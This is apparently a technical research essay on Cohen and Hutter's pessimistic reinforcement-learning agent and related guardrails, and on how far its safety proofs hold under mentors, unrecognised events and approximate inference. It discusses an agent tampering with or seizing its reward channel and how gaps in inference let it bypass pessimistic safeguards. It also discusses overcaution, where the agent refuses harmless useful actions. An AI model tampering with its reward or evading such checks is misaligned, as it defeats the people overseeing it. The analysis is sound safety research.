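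A single β can cover many events. The proof fails only if the weight of $\mu$ falls too far, which doesn't depend on the event the designers have in mind. So the β above covers every unprecedented event whose $c_E$ is at least $2^{-20}$, with a single 1% chance of failure for all of them together. The designers therefore don't have to write $E$ down, or even think of it. In his post on the agent he designed with Hutter, Cohen gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead", and notes that the designers need only an upper bound on the event's computational complexity. That bound shows that some β will work, but to know which one, they also need lower bounds on $c_E$ and $w(\mu)$.

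Cohen and colleagues use almost the same construction to attack a different safeguard. Developers often train a language model to seek reward while penalizing it for straying from a base policy, which predicts what a trusted person would do. If the base policy is a Bayesian average over models of that person, some of those models may match the person's behaviour until an unprecedented event and pursue reward afterwards. These models keep their share of the weight because they fit the data perfectly, so an agent that waits for such an event can then pursue nearly maximal reward with only a modest penalty. The agent keeps getting this opportunity because the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Models that experience can't rule out therefore weaken this safeguard, although they protect an agent that plans for the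 worst case.

### Starting with the mentor in charge

A prior weight of $2^{-10}$ on the exact truth about the world is extremely optimistic. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor can choose the first $N$ actions, and the agent can then use its posterior as its new prior. By then, many wrong models will have made bad predictions and lost most of their weight to $\mu$ and to models that agree with it.

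| $w(\mu)$ when the agent takes over | $c_E$ | Largest $1-\beta$ for a 1% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-10}$ | $2^{-20}$ | $9.3\times10^{-12}$ |
| 1/4 | $2^{-20}$ | $2.4\times10^{-9}$ |
| 1/2 | $2^{-20}$ | $4.8\times10^{-9}$ |
| 1/2 | $2^{-100}$ | $3.9\times10^{-33}$ |

A mentor-led start can't raise $w(\mu)$ to 1. If the mentor only does ordinary work, nothing distinguishes $\mu$ from the distal model, so a distal model that began with three times the weight of $\mu$ would keep $w(\mu)$ at or below 25%. This matters less than the fact that the mentor's work doesn't change $c_E$, because $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ gain weight together. A long start can make up for the difficulty of describing the world, but not the difficulty of describing the event.

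### Actions the mentor would never take

Corollary 12 applies the theorem to the event "the mentor would never take this action in this situation". By definition, the mentor never causes this event. The theorem implies that the agent probably won't be the first to cause it, so it probably never happens. The probability that the agent never takes such an action approaches 1 as β approaches 1.

The corollary could rule out tampering using a description of the mentor instead of a description of tampering. For example, a mentor might pick up a sheet of paper but would never raise it to the lens, so the corollary would cover raising it. But $\mu_E$ must then contain a program that works out what the mentor would never do. For a human mentor, that program could be very long and $c_E$ correspondingly small. If the mentor would cover the lens even once in a billion times, the corollary does not apply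 to covering the lens, and so does not stop the agent from doing it whenever that would increase its reward.

### Plans that lead to tampering later

The theorem concerns actions that cause $E$ immediately. Suppose the agent writes a script that will make a robot arm cover the display tomorrow. Writing the script is not itself $E$. Just before the script runs, every action leads to $E$, so every policy scores 0 and the agent asks its mentor. The mentor chooses some harmless action and the script covers the display, which does not contradict the theorem.

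Corollary 14 removes most of the agent's motive for writing the script. Cohen and Hutter call an event possibly instrumentally useful if a policy could cause it at some future time and still have a positive value. They show that, with at least the probability in Theorem 11, no unprecedented event within the complexity limit is useful in this sense to the pessimistic agent. They describe the result as fairly trivial, since the proof again rests on the zero that $\mu_E$ assigns. But it means the agent cannot expect any reward from a covered display in the worst case, and so has no reason to arrange one.

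The agent could still cause tampering as a side effect of actions that increase its reward. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gives rewards more than 100 steps away less than 0.003% of the total weight, so it would give them all up for a slightly larger gain now. It would try to prevent the tampering once it was close, but by then it might be too late.

In a post on Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen suggests treating "this action will eventually cause $E$ with at least a certain probability" as a separate event. The theorem would then apply to writing the script. Cohen acknowledges that this event may be harder to compute than $E$, because recognizing it requires a forecast.

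### Recognizing tampering from the history

Let $E$ now be "the agent interferes with its reward channel". For the theorem to apply, a program must be able to decide whether $E$ is happening from the agent's history and next action alone. The history contains only actions, observations and rewards, but tampering happens in the outside world. $E$ therefore has to mean something like "given this history, the next action will probably interfere with the channel". If two situations have the same history and next action, the program must give the same answer in both, even if the action would cover the lens with paper in one and miss it in the other.

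The program decides before the next observation arrives, so tampering can't hide itself by falsifying that observation. Other guards are more exposed to such concealment. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a system that blocks actions whose estimated risk of harm is too high. They point out that if it judges harm from only part of the recorded state, an agent might steer towards unusual states in which harm occurs but the record shows none. Cohen and Hutter's agent could face a similar problem in two stages if it first lost the side camera that would have shown it standing near the lens.

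The program must also be fast. Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's world models include every model that a computer can run within some limit on time and memory. Running $\mu_E$ means running $\mu$ and checking for $E$ at every step, so over $t$ steps each check must fit within the time limit divided by $t$. If the models may take time proportional to $t^3$, a check may take time proportional to $t^2$. If they are limited to time proportional to $t$, a check must finish in a fixed time regardless of $t$, so it can't read the whole history. If the class allows every polynomial running time, any polynomial-time check is fast enough.

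It is unclear whether tampering passes this test. To judge what an action will probably do to the camera, a program might have to consider many possible arrangements of the room that fit the record, which could take longer than predicting one observation. If the check is too slow, $\mu_E$ may be missing from the agent's models. In that case $c_E$ is zero, the theorem gives no guarantee, and the agent's restraint depends on other models, such as the distal one. Cohen and Hutter note that the proof works for any class of models in which adding the zero-reward clause to a model gives another model in the class, so designers have some room to fix this by building the class around events they want to cover.

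### When tampering has already happened

If $E$ happens once and the agent then receives any reward above zero, that reward was impossible under $\mu_E$, so the weight of $\mu_E$ drops to zero and never recovers. Since the designers keep all actual rewards above a small minimum, one occurrence of $E$ is enough to rule out $\mu_E$.

It may not matter who or what sets the precedent. If $E$ is "something other than the box is in front of the camera", a technician with a cleaning cloth could do it, and so could a moth. The host's suggestion in the Hear This Idea interview, to hold up sheets of paper during training, would be counterproductive here, because any reward that arrived after the demonstration would refute the models that make the pessimistic agent avoid using paper to block the camera.

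A narrower event can remain unprecedented after an incident. After the technician's visit, "the agent covers the camera" is still unprecedented, and the agent still has a model in which doing so ends all reward. But a narrower event usually takes more code to recognize. If it takes ten more bits, $1-\beta$ must be 1,024 times smaller, or about $9.1\times10^{-15}$ in the worked example. Designers who want to rely on the theorem should therefore choose β for the narrowest description of tampering that is likely to remain unprecedented after the usual mishaps, rather than for the simplest one they can think of.

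Ordinary work can also count as interference if the definition is broad. A cleaning robot changes the light in a room and sometimes passes in front of the camera, so interference of this kind would have a precedent within the first hour. A narrow definition might leave out the method the agent eventually finds, such as changing a memory cell or persuading the person who types in the score. One β can cover several narrow events if each is simple enough and none has happened before.

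### If the true environment is missing

The theorem assumes that one of the agent's world models is exactly right. Bengio and colleagues need the same assumption for their bounds on harm, and they illustrate it with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory. The committee's most alarming prediction is a safe estimate of the risk only because that person is a member. They note that even if no theory is exactly right, the posterior can still settle on the theories closest to the truth when the data are independent samples, but an agent's data are not independent when its actions affect what it sees next.

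Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's class of world models includes a true one. They can make this assumption nearly harmless by including every computable world model, but then nobody can run the agent. With a smaller class, the real world may be too complicated for any of the models to be true. If so, the bound fails, because the martingale argument needs a true model.

The mechanism may well still work without the true model, though. The proof uses the true model only to guarantee that some model always keeps a reasonable weight. Any other model can have a copy with the same zero-reward clause, and that copy also gives a value of 0 to an action that causes $E$. Suppose an inaccurate model holds 1% of the weight and its copy has $2^{-20}$ times as much. The copy then has a weight of about $9.5\times10^{-9}$, far above the $9.3\times10^{-12}$ that guarantees it a place in the set. So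 for this purpose, lacking the true model is less serious than a tampering event that the models can't recognize. Lacking the true model matters more for delayed tampering, because an inaccurate model may not predict that a script will cover the display tomorrow.

### If the mentor tampers

The theorem does not cover steps at which the mentor chooses the action. If the mentor covers the display and a reward arrives, this refutes $\mu_E$ just as an accident would. From then on, the agent may itself cover the display whenever doing so looks best under its remaining models.

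A mentor could tamper without malice. Cohen and Hutter warn, in discussing earlier systems where a human oversees an agent, that the human may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster. They trust a mentor more to avoid disasters than to recognize them, because a complicated failure is hard to cause by accident. That is reasonable for an elaborate scheme to take over a data centre, but less so for accidentally leaning in front of a camera. The agent also asks for help whenever every option looks worthless, and the mentor is likely to find those situations unfamiliar. If the mentor had a 1 in 100,000 chance of tampering each time, 1,000 requests would add about one percentage point to the risk, as much as the designers allowed for everything else.

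Cohen (2023), in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, therefore states the result for novel events that a mentor would never cause. A related theorem can hold even if the mentor is only unlikely to cause them. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an agent that imitates a demonstrator, deliberately underestimates the probability of each action, and asks for another demonstration with the leftover probability. The theorem bounds the probability of an event with the imitator in charge if the event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout. That agent copies behaviour and does not plan for reward, so the result can't simply replace Theorem 11 for an agent that plans for reward.

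## What is proved about performance, and what the caution costs

An agent that asked its mentor at every step would satisfy Theorem 11 but be useless, since the mentor would do all the work. So Cohen and Hutter also prove results about how much reward the pessimistic agent earns and how often it asks for help. These results hold for every β below 1, but they describe only the agent's behavior in the distant future, and the β that Theorem 11 requires may make the agent take a very long time to reach that behavior.

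### Matching the mentor

Write $\pi^\beta$ for the pessimistic policy and $\pi^m$ for the mentor's. Corollary 6 states that, with probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\,\Big[V_\mu^{\pi^\beta}(h_{<t})-V_\mu^{\pi^m}(h_{<t})\Big]\;\ge\;0.$$

For any gap, however small, there is a time after which the value of the agent's policy never falls short of the mentor's by more than that gap. This result requires the agent's world models to include the true environment and its mentor models to include the mentor's actual policy, but the mentor need not perform well.

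The proof is by contradiction. As evidence accumulates, every world model either loses its weight or comes to predict correctly the results of what the agent actually does. Suppose the mentor's policy kept being worth noticeably more than the agent's. The true environment and the mentor's real policy both keep some weight, so the agent would keep drawing them together, and the random number $Z$ would sometimes be small enough for it to ask the mentor. It would sometimes ask at many steps in a row, and its plausible models would come to predict those stretches correctly. If the mentor's advantage lay within the next $k$ steps, the agent would then see it even in the worst case and copy it. So the advantage must lie more than $k$ steps away, for every $k$. But discounting makes sufficiently distant rewards too small to produce a noticeable gap. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, all rewards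 29 or more steps away are together worth less than 0.05, so they can't account for a gap of 0.05.

The probability that the agent asks the mentor tends to zero (Corollary 7). Once the agent's pessimistic value is about as high as anything the mentor might achieve, $X$ rarely exceeds $Y+Z$. Rohin Shah summarizes the result as the agent asking only finitely often, which is stronger than what Cohen and Hutter prove. If the probability of asking at step $t$ were $1/t$, for example, it would tend to zero, and the agent would ask only about 14 times in its first million steps, but it would never stop asking. Only the requests triggered by a pessimistic value of zero are certain to end.

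### Beating a mentor who flips coins

Cohen and Hutter give an example in which raising β towards 1 does not make the agent indistinguishable from its mentor. Two actions, heads and tails, give rewards of 1 and 0.5. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin and so averages 0.75. For any β, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half with probability 1 (Theorem 15), so an observer who watches for long enough will become confident that the agent's actions do not come from a fair coin.

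The theorem follows from Corollary 6 and the effect of discounting. The mentor's value is 0.75 at every moment, so the agent's must eventually be at least about 0.75 at every moment. An agent that alternated between tails and heads would fall short whenever tails came next, because the smaller reward would come first and count for more. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its value at those moments would be 0.737. The agent has to play extra heads to avoid falling short.

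The guaranteed improvement is small. The constants in the proof give a share of heads of at least 51% for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 50.07% for $\gamma = 0.99$. The agent may do much better, but a high β would hinder the best policy, which is to play heads every time. The first run of twenty heads is an unprecedented event, so the agent will probably leave the mentor to complete it. A mentor flipping alone would need about two million flips on average to produce such a run. Until one occurs, the agent could at best repeat nineteen heads and a tail, for an average reward of 0.975.

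### Why there is no deadline

Neither corollary gives a time bound. The agent might match its mentor after a thousand steps or a trillion. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for agents in general environments, except bounds on how well an agent predicts the results of its own policy.

The usual finite guarantee in reinforcement learning is a bound on regret, which is the expected reward of the best possible policy minus that of the agent's policy. A useful bound shows that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two small environments to explain why no agent can have such a bound in every environment. In one, action *a* gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action *b* leads to a state that the agent can't leave, which Kosoy calls a trap, and where the reward is always 0. In the other, *a* and *b* are swapped.

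Suppose an agent doesn't know which of the two environments it is in and starts with *a* with probability $p$. It loses almost everything with probability $1-p$ in the first environment and with probability $p$ in the second. One of these probabilities is at least one half, so in at least one environment the agent expects to lose at least about half of the possible rewards, whether there are 1,000 or a million. More experience doesn't help, because the agent learns which action was fatal only by taking it.

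Many theorists avoid the problem of traps by assuming that there are none or that the agent starts afresh after each episode. Others measure each period's loss from wherever the agent has ended up. Corollary 6 is similar, because it compares the values of the agent and the mentor from the agent's own history. Suppose the agent wrecks the only machine in the factory at step 50, and nobody can earn more than 0.1 per step afterwards. The mentor would do no better from step 51 onwards, so the agent counts as matching the mentor. Corollary 6 therefore can't show that the agent avoids traps, and the case for that rests on pessimism.

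A stronger performance guarantee could make an agent less safe. Kosoy notes that algorithms with low regret in the forgiving sense, across sufficiently general environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter because they keep exploring. In separate work, Cohen and Hutter similarly found that asymptotic optimality, the property of eventually doing as well as the best policy, rules out safe behaviour in general environments.

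### The cost of refusing harmless firsts

Theorem 11 applies to useful events as well as harmful ones. In the 1,000-step example, ordinary work yields a reward of 0.8 per step. Suppose the room also contains a second machine that nobody has ever switched on, and that working with it would yield 0.9. Suppose also that "the agent switches on the second machine" takes as much code to recognize as "the agent covers the display", so that $c_E$ is $2^{-20}$ for both. If the true environment has a weight of 1/2 when the agent takes over, the designers need $1-\beta$ to be at most $4.8\times10^{-9}$ to limit the chance of failure to 1%.

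At that β, the plausible set includes a model in which covering the display ends all reward, and another in which switching on the machine does too. So the agent does neither, and earns 800 instead of 900. If the mentor switches on the machine after 200 steps, the next reward rules out the second model. The agent can then use the machine for the remaining 800 steps and earn 880 in total.

A mentor who doesn't know about the machine won't switch it on. The agent may sample a mentor model that would switch it on, which predicts a reward of 0.9 per step, compared with 0.8 for the agent's own policy. With $Z$ uniform between 0 and 2, the agent then has a 5% chance of asking the mentor to act. Each time it asks, the real mentor does ordinary work, and mentor models that would use the machine lose weight. The requests gradually stop, and the machine stays off. Corollaries 6 and 7 both hold throughout,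 because the mentor also earns 0.8.

The designers can't limit this cost to events as simple as the one they fear. Their β allows for a hundredfold fall in the true environment's weight. As long as no such fall happens, the set also includes models in which ruin follows events that take up to 6.6 more bits to describe, and there could be a hundred times as many of those events.

Pessimism also makes the agent decline experiments that would increase its reward on average. Suppose the agent doesn't know what the second machine does and gives equal weight to two models. In one, the machine raises the reward to 1 per step, and in the other, using it gives no reward. Trying the machine once then yields an expected total reward of 899.6, compared with 800 for never trying it. An expected-reward maximizer would try it, and its designers would be glad. The pessimistic agent declines, just as it declines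 the tampering experiment of holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera. The two experiments have the same predicted totals, so a rule based only on predicted reward can't permit one and forbid the other.

### Whether any β is both safe and useful

In the post that introduced Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen wrote that he expected a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it started to act for itself, and to be less likely to exceed human performance, though he had not tried to prove the latter. He was unsure how useful the agent would be if its level of pessimism, β, were high enough for confidence in its safety. Shah, commenting on the post, took this to mean that the agent might always defer to its mentor.

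Taken literally, Corollary 7 rules out the agent deferring forever for any fixed β, but the agent could still defer for longer than anyone would run it. Some new events are unavoidable, such as reaching the thousandth step. If the plausible set includes a model in which reward stops at that step, every policy has a pessimistic value of zero when the step arrives, and the agent has to defer. Even before then, its pessimistic value can include little more than the rewards due before the milestone, so it defers more often as the milestone approaches. The next reward after the milestone refutes the model, but a higher β would lengthen the wait because it admits more models of this kind, each with its own milestone.

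Shah compares pessimism to impact measures, which penalize an agent for changing the world, whether for better or worse. Both methods are meant to prevent catastrophe without any account of what people value. Shah doubts that such a method can be safe enough to rule out all catastrophes and still useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. The second machine supports this doubt, since it differs from the sheet of paper only in that people want one used and not the other. Still, Shah thinks the idea is worth pursuing and considers risk aversion in new situations an underrated approach to safety.

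In an appendix to their paper, Cohen and Hutter argue that pessimistic agents can be useful, though they do not address Shah directly. They argue that an agent with β near 0 would be close to optimal, which humans are not. Unless performance drops sharply as β rises, more pessimistic agents should still do somewhat better than a human mentor. To judge how a 99% pessimistic agent would compare, they suggest asking how often people fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what they have seen. Their hesitant answer is "very often". Cohen similarly said in the Hear This Idea interview that he expected the results of ordinary human actions to support much confident generalization, so that only a very strange model would predict harm from a modest improvement.

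This argument is persuasive at β = 0.99, but Theorem 11 guarantees nothing at that value, because its lower bound on the probability of safety is about −21,000 with the weights in the second-machine example. At the β that the designers need, which begins with eight nines, the agent can leave out a strange model only if its weight is extremely small. The model in which the machine ends all reward has a weight of about one in two million, which is small enough to leave out at 0.99 but far too large at eight nines. At 0.99, the agent would therefore probably use the machine and outperform its mentor. It would also leave out the matching model for the covered display, so it would depend on a distal model to keep it from tampering. Cohen's intuition that a distal model can do this at a much lower β may be right, but then the case for safety is informal as well.

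An imitation learner, which predicts what a person would do and does it, could also match its mentor while asking for help less and less often, so Cohen and Hutter recognize that their agent has to beat some mentors to be worth building. Cohen said in the interview that he would prefer everyone to stick with imitation learning and not use his other proposals. He reasoned that no human has ever taken over the world, so an accurate imitator would be making an obvious mistake if it did. He acknowledged that not everyone in AI safety finds imitation so reassuring. He offers pessimism for people who are unwilling to stop at human performance.

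### A regret bound with a better adviser

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning also lets the agent hand over individual actions, here to an adviser, but Kosoy assumes more and proves a bound with explicit rates. The agent has finitely many hypotheses, each describing the adviser's behavior and an environment with finitely many states and actions. It repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random according to its probability and for a while follows the policy that is best under that hypothesis. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. If every remaining hypothesis gives the adviser some chance of taking the intended action in the current state, the agent takes it, and otherwise it delegates.

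The check keeps the agent out of traps because the adviser never enters one. Kosoy also requires that in every state, the adviser has a probability greater than some $\varepsilon$ of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. This lets the agent approach the best possible policy and not just the adviser's. It is enough for the adviser to pick the best action 2% of the time and avoid disaster otherwise.

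Let $N$ be the number of hypotheses, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions, and $\bar{t}$ a measure of how costly a recoverable mistake can be. For $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is at most

$$C\left[N^6\,\ln N\,\Big(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}+|\mathcal{A}|\Big)(\bar{t}+1)(1-\gamma)\right]^{1/4},$$

where $C$ is a constant that Kosoy does not calculate. The number of delegations grows roughly as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Think of $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the agent's horizon. If it becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls tenfold and the number of delegations rises about tenfold, so the adviser handles a share of the steps that is 1,000 times smaller.

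The bound is very loose unless the horizon is very long. With $C = 1$, ten actions, $\varepsilon$ = 1%, $\bar{t} = 10$ and ten hypotheses, the horizon must exceed about 2.8 billion steps before the bound falls below 1, the regret of an agent that earns nothing when the best policy earns the maximum. With 1,000 hypotheses instead, it must exceed $8\times10^{21}$ steps. Kosoy expects that other kinds of bound are possible, such as one based on the number of states. The designers must also fix the horizon in advance, because the algorithm's settings depend on it.

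None of this covers the tampering experiment. All of Kosoy's hypotheses share a single known reward function, so the agent already knows what earns reward and has nothing to test. If covering the display were the best action in the long run, an adviser who never did it would also violate the condition on $\varepsilon$, and the bound would no longer apply. Corollary 6 still applies in that case because it assumes so little about the mentor.

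### Vetoing actions by a cautious estimate of harm

Bengio and colleagues apply pessimism to harm instead of reward. Their guardrail estimates the risk of an action to decide whether to veto it. It ranks theories of the world by posterior weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. The risk estimate is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. With weights of 60%, 25%, 12% and 3%, an α of 0.1 keeps the first three theories and an α of 0.02 keeps all four. Lowering α thus has much the same effect as raising β.

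Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail's estimate is never below the true probability of harm, at any step or for any action. The bound does not limit how far the guardrail can overestimate harm.

The guardrail could also protect the record of harm from tampering. The harm label marks harm that has occurred under one theory, and harm that the system has recorded under another. Both theories fit the data equally well while the recorder works, so a small enough α probably keeps both. If interference with the recorder is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can veto the first attempt. But after one successful attempt, the first theory may lose most of its weight.

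Bengio and colleagues tested how much reward the guardrail's caution gives up, using a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and a hidden list marks which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of marked features it has, and each reward varies randomly around that average. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. The machine explodes and ends the episode if a single reward exceeds a threshold, set at about the average reward expected from the best arm. The arms with the highest average rewards therefore tend to be the most dangerous. The researchers designed the test this way to imitate cases where reward conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each.

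With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were common. The agent earned more by taking these risks, but when the guardrail tolerated a 10% risk per action, early explosions became frequent enough to reduce total reward. A steady 10% risk per action would end about 93% of episodes early. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward, even when it tolerated larger risks.

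In between, the guardrail performed much like a simpler one that averages the probability of harm over all theories. In some settings it had more explosions and less reward than the simpler guardrail, and in others the reverse. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that worst-case estimates achieve safety with less loss of reward than averages do, even though conditions were favourable, since one of the agent's theories was exactly right and there were few enough theories to compute their weights exactly.

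The true list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem would require an α below about 0.00001 to limit the chance of failure to 1%. An α that small is at the end of the range where the guardrail rejected almost everything.

A large α also usually led the guardrail to underestimate the harm from actions with a true risk of 50%. This less obvious drawback appeared in a separate test, in which Bengio and colleagues had an agent choose arms at random, with no vetoes or explosions, and compared the guardrail's estimates with the true probabilities. The guardrail overestimated harm much more often than the theorem guarantees, but with a large α, most of the overestimates were for less dangerous actions.

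Bengio and colleagues list how to limit overcaution as the first open problem for their approach. They note that some simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions even when they fit an arbitrarily large dataset. As a possible remedy, they suggest Cohen and Hutter's method of having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour.

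## What approximate inference does to the guarantee

Bengio and colleagues could compute every weight exactly because their slot machine allowed only 1,024 theories. An agent that models cameras, rooms and people would need far more world models than any computer could check. It would have to approximate the exact posterior with something computable, such as a random sample of models, an ensemble of trained networks or a single network. Theorem 11 does not cover such an agent, so the agent's restraint depends on which steps of the proof still hold under the approximation.

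### Four steps that need exact inference

The proof relies on one world model, $\mu_E$, which matches the true environment $\mu$ until the event $E$ happens and predicts zero reward from then on. As long as $E$ is unprecedented, four things have to hold at every step:

1. The agent's class of world models includes $\mu_E$.
2. The weight of $\mu_E$ stays at a fixed fraction, $c_E$, of the weight of $\mu$.
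3. That weight is large enough to put $\mu_E$ in the plausible set.
4. When the agent evaluates a policy that would cause $E$, its search for the lowest value finds the 0 that $\mu_E$ assigns.

Cohen and Hutter secure the first condition with an assumption about computing time. The second follows from Bayes' rule, they secure the third by raising β, and the fourth follows from the definition of a minimum. An approximation can break any of the four, and the guarantee no longer holds if even one is broken.

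Tests on past data would not reveal such a break, because until $E$ happens, an agent that has lost $\mu_E$ predicts as well as one that has kept it. For the same reason, training a network to predict better does not push it to represent $\mu_E$.

### An algorithm that keeps the guarantee

In an appendix, Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm for their agent that approximates the planning but computes the plausible set exactly. It goes through the world models in decreasing order of prior weight and computes each one's posterior weight by Bayes' rule, leaving out the final rescaling. The rescaling factor is an infinite sum, but the algorithm can bound it. No model can give the history a probability above 1, so the unchecked models can add at most their combined prior weight to the sum. The algorithm stops once these bounds determine which models belong in the set.

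This can take an extremely long time. Suppose the history includes 1,000 flips of a fair coin, and $\mu_E$ has a prior weight of $2^{-30}$. Its weight before rescaling is then at most $2^{-1030}$. An unchecked model with a prior weight of $2^{-1029}$ might have predicted every flip correctly, in which case it would outrank $\mu_E$. To be sure that $\mu_E$ belongs in the set, the algorithm has to check every model whose prior weight is above $2^{-1030}$.

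The planning step is also slow. The algorithm looks ahead until the remaining rewards are too small to matter, which takes 44 steps for a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01. It examines every possible future of that length. With only two actions and two possible rewards per step, there are $4^{44}$ futures, or about $3\times10^{26}$.

The algorithm takes the minimum over the plausible set again at each step of each future, whereas the agent's definition fixes one world model for a policy's whole future. Letting the worst model change between steps can only lower a policy's score, so a policy that causes $E$ immediately still scores 0 if $\mu_E$ is in the set, and the rest of the proof of Theorem 11 still holds.

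But the extra pessimism makes the agent less useful. In the earlier two-lever example, one lever gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives nothing. By the definition, trying the left lever and switching if it fails has a worst total of 999 over 1,000 steps. In the algorithm, the worst model at every step is the one in which the lever just pulled gives nothing, so every policy scores 0 and the agent asks its mentor. The algorithm is far more cautious here than the pessimistic policy, which Cohen and Hutter present it as closely approximating.

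They concede that the agent is tractable only when its class of models is very simple. They hope that better heuristics for Bayesian reasoning in general will also make pessimism practical. Whether that works depends on what the heuristics leave out.

### When the crucial model is missing

One common heuristic is to draw models at random, with probabilities equal to their posterior weights, and ignore the rest. In the worked example for Theorem 11, $\mu_E$ started with a weight of $2^{-30}$. At that weight, an agent would have to draw about 3.2 billion samples for a 95% chance of getting $\mu_E$ at least once.

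| Weight of the model | Samples for a 95% chance of drawing it |
|---|---|
| $2^{-10}$ | 3,100 |
| $2^{-20}$ | 3.1 million |
| $2^{-30}$ | 3.2 billion |
| $2^{-100}$ | $3.8\times10^{30}$ |

The agent's samples must include $\mu_E$ at every step. An agent that draws 3.2 billion fresh samples per step will miss $\mu_E$ at about 50 of its first 1,000 steps. To keep the total chance of a miss below 1% over those steps, it needs about 12 billion samples per step. If it draws samples only once and reuses them, a miss leaves it unprotected for life.

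The agent could instead use a copy of some other model with the same zero-reward clause added. If every model has such a copy with $2^{-20}$ of the original's weight, the copies together hold about $2^{-20}$ of the total weight, and 3.1 million samples are enough. Each additional bit needed to describe $E$ doubles the number of samples required.

Leaving a model out of the agent's sample can reverse its decision. This example follows from the definitions, not from an experiment. Suppose the sample contains two world models. Ordinary work is worth 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, while seizing the reward channel is worth 0.95 in the first and 0.9 in the second. If the first model is true, $\mu_E$ also assigns 0.8 to ordinary work but assigns 0 to seizing the channel.

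| | First model | Second model | $\mu_E$ | Lowest value without $\mu_E$ | Lowest value with $\mu_E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Seize the channel | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Without $\mu_E$ in the set of models, seizing the channel has a much higher worst-case value than ordinary work. Adding $\mu_E$ makes the agent prefer ordinary work again. Taking a minimum therefore doesn't guarantee caution, because over the wrong set of models it can favour tampering as strongly as an average would.

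Designers could handle an event they have in mind, such as paper in front of the camera, by writing the zero-reward clause into a model by hand. But this would lose the theorem's main advantage, that one β covers events nobody has thought of.

Even an agent that starts with the right models can lose them. A particle filter, a standard method of approximate inference, represents the posterior with a fixed number of copies of models. After each batch of data, it draws a new collection from the old one, favouring models that predicted well. Suppose the filter holds a million copies, only one copy has the zero-reward clause, and all the copies predict equally well. The clause's expected share stays the same, as Bayes' rule requires, but there is about a 37% chance that the next collection won't contain it. The chance that it has disappeared rises to about 84% after ten rounds, and later draws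 alone cannot restore it.

### Ensembles and weak searches

An ensemble replaces the plausible set with, say, ten networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The agent values each action at the minimum of their predictions, so it needs only one network to predict that covering the display ends all reward. If each network had an independent 20% chance of predicting this, at least one of the ten would do so 89% of the time.

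But the networks share data, architecture and training method, so their errors are not independent. If no covered display appears in the data, all ten may extrapolate the same way and predict that reward follows the camera, in which case a hundred networks would do no better. Cohen and colleagues call ensembles a possible step in the right direction, but where catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers every relevant mode of the posterior, meaning every relevant cluster of models that fit the data. The same worry applies to ensembles of reward models, which estimate how people would score a language model's output.

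A single network might in principle learn the whole posterior through training. In *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025), Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues tested how close networks come to this. They built a family of about 12,000 random processes that generate sequences of symbols, simple enough for a computer to calculate the exact Bayesian prediction at every point. They then trained four sizes of Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict sequences without being told which process generated them.

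The networks' predictions were close to the exact ones after a long sequence had identified the process. They were much worse after the first few symbols, when many processes still fitted. Larger networks had smaller errors at this stage, but the errors persisted at every size, and extra training on short sequences did not significantly reduce them. Gagnon and colleagues also tried a separate network that samples possible processes and averages over them. This helped the smaller Transformers, but the largest did worse with it.

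These were small networks on an artificial task, so the result may not hold for much larger systems. It is still discouraging for pessimism, which matters most when many hypotheses remain open. The test was also lenient for this purpose, since it scored only the averaged prediction. A model with a weight of $2^{-20}$ shifts that average by about one part in a million, so a network could score almost perfectly and still lack $\mu_E$.

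Having the right models doesn't help if the agent can't find the worst one for each policy. Suppose a fast search finds the worst model for 99% of policies, and the agent considers 1,000 ways of tampering, all with a true worst case of 0. For about ten of them, the search misses $\mu_E$ and returns a value of 0.9. Ordinary work scores 0.8, so the agent picks one of the ten. If the search's errors are independent, the chance that it makes none in 1,000 attempts is about 1 in 23,000. An agent that looks for the highest score will tend to find the policies whose scores are too high, and the more policies it considers, the more accurate its search for the worst model must be.

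### When poor inference makes an agent safer

Approximation can also remove the incentive to test the proximal model, because the learner may be too coarse to represent it. In the 1,000-step example, such a learner expects to lose 0.8 by covering the display and to gain nothing. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues similarly assume, when they warn about reward-seeking agents, that the agent is clever enough to recognize strategies such as taking control of its reward.

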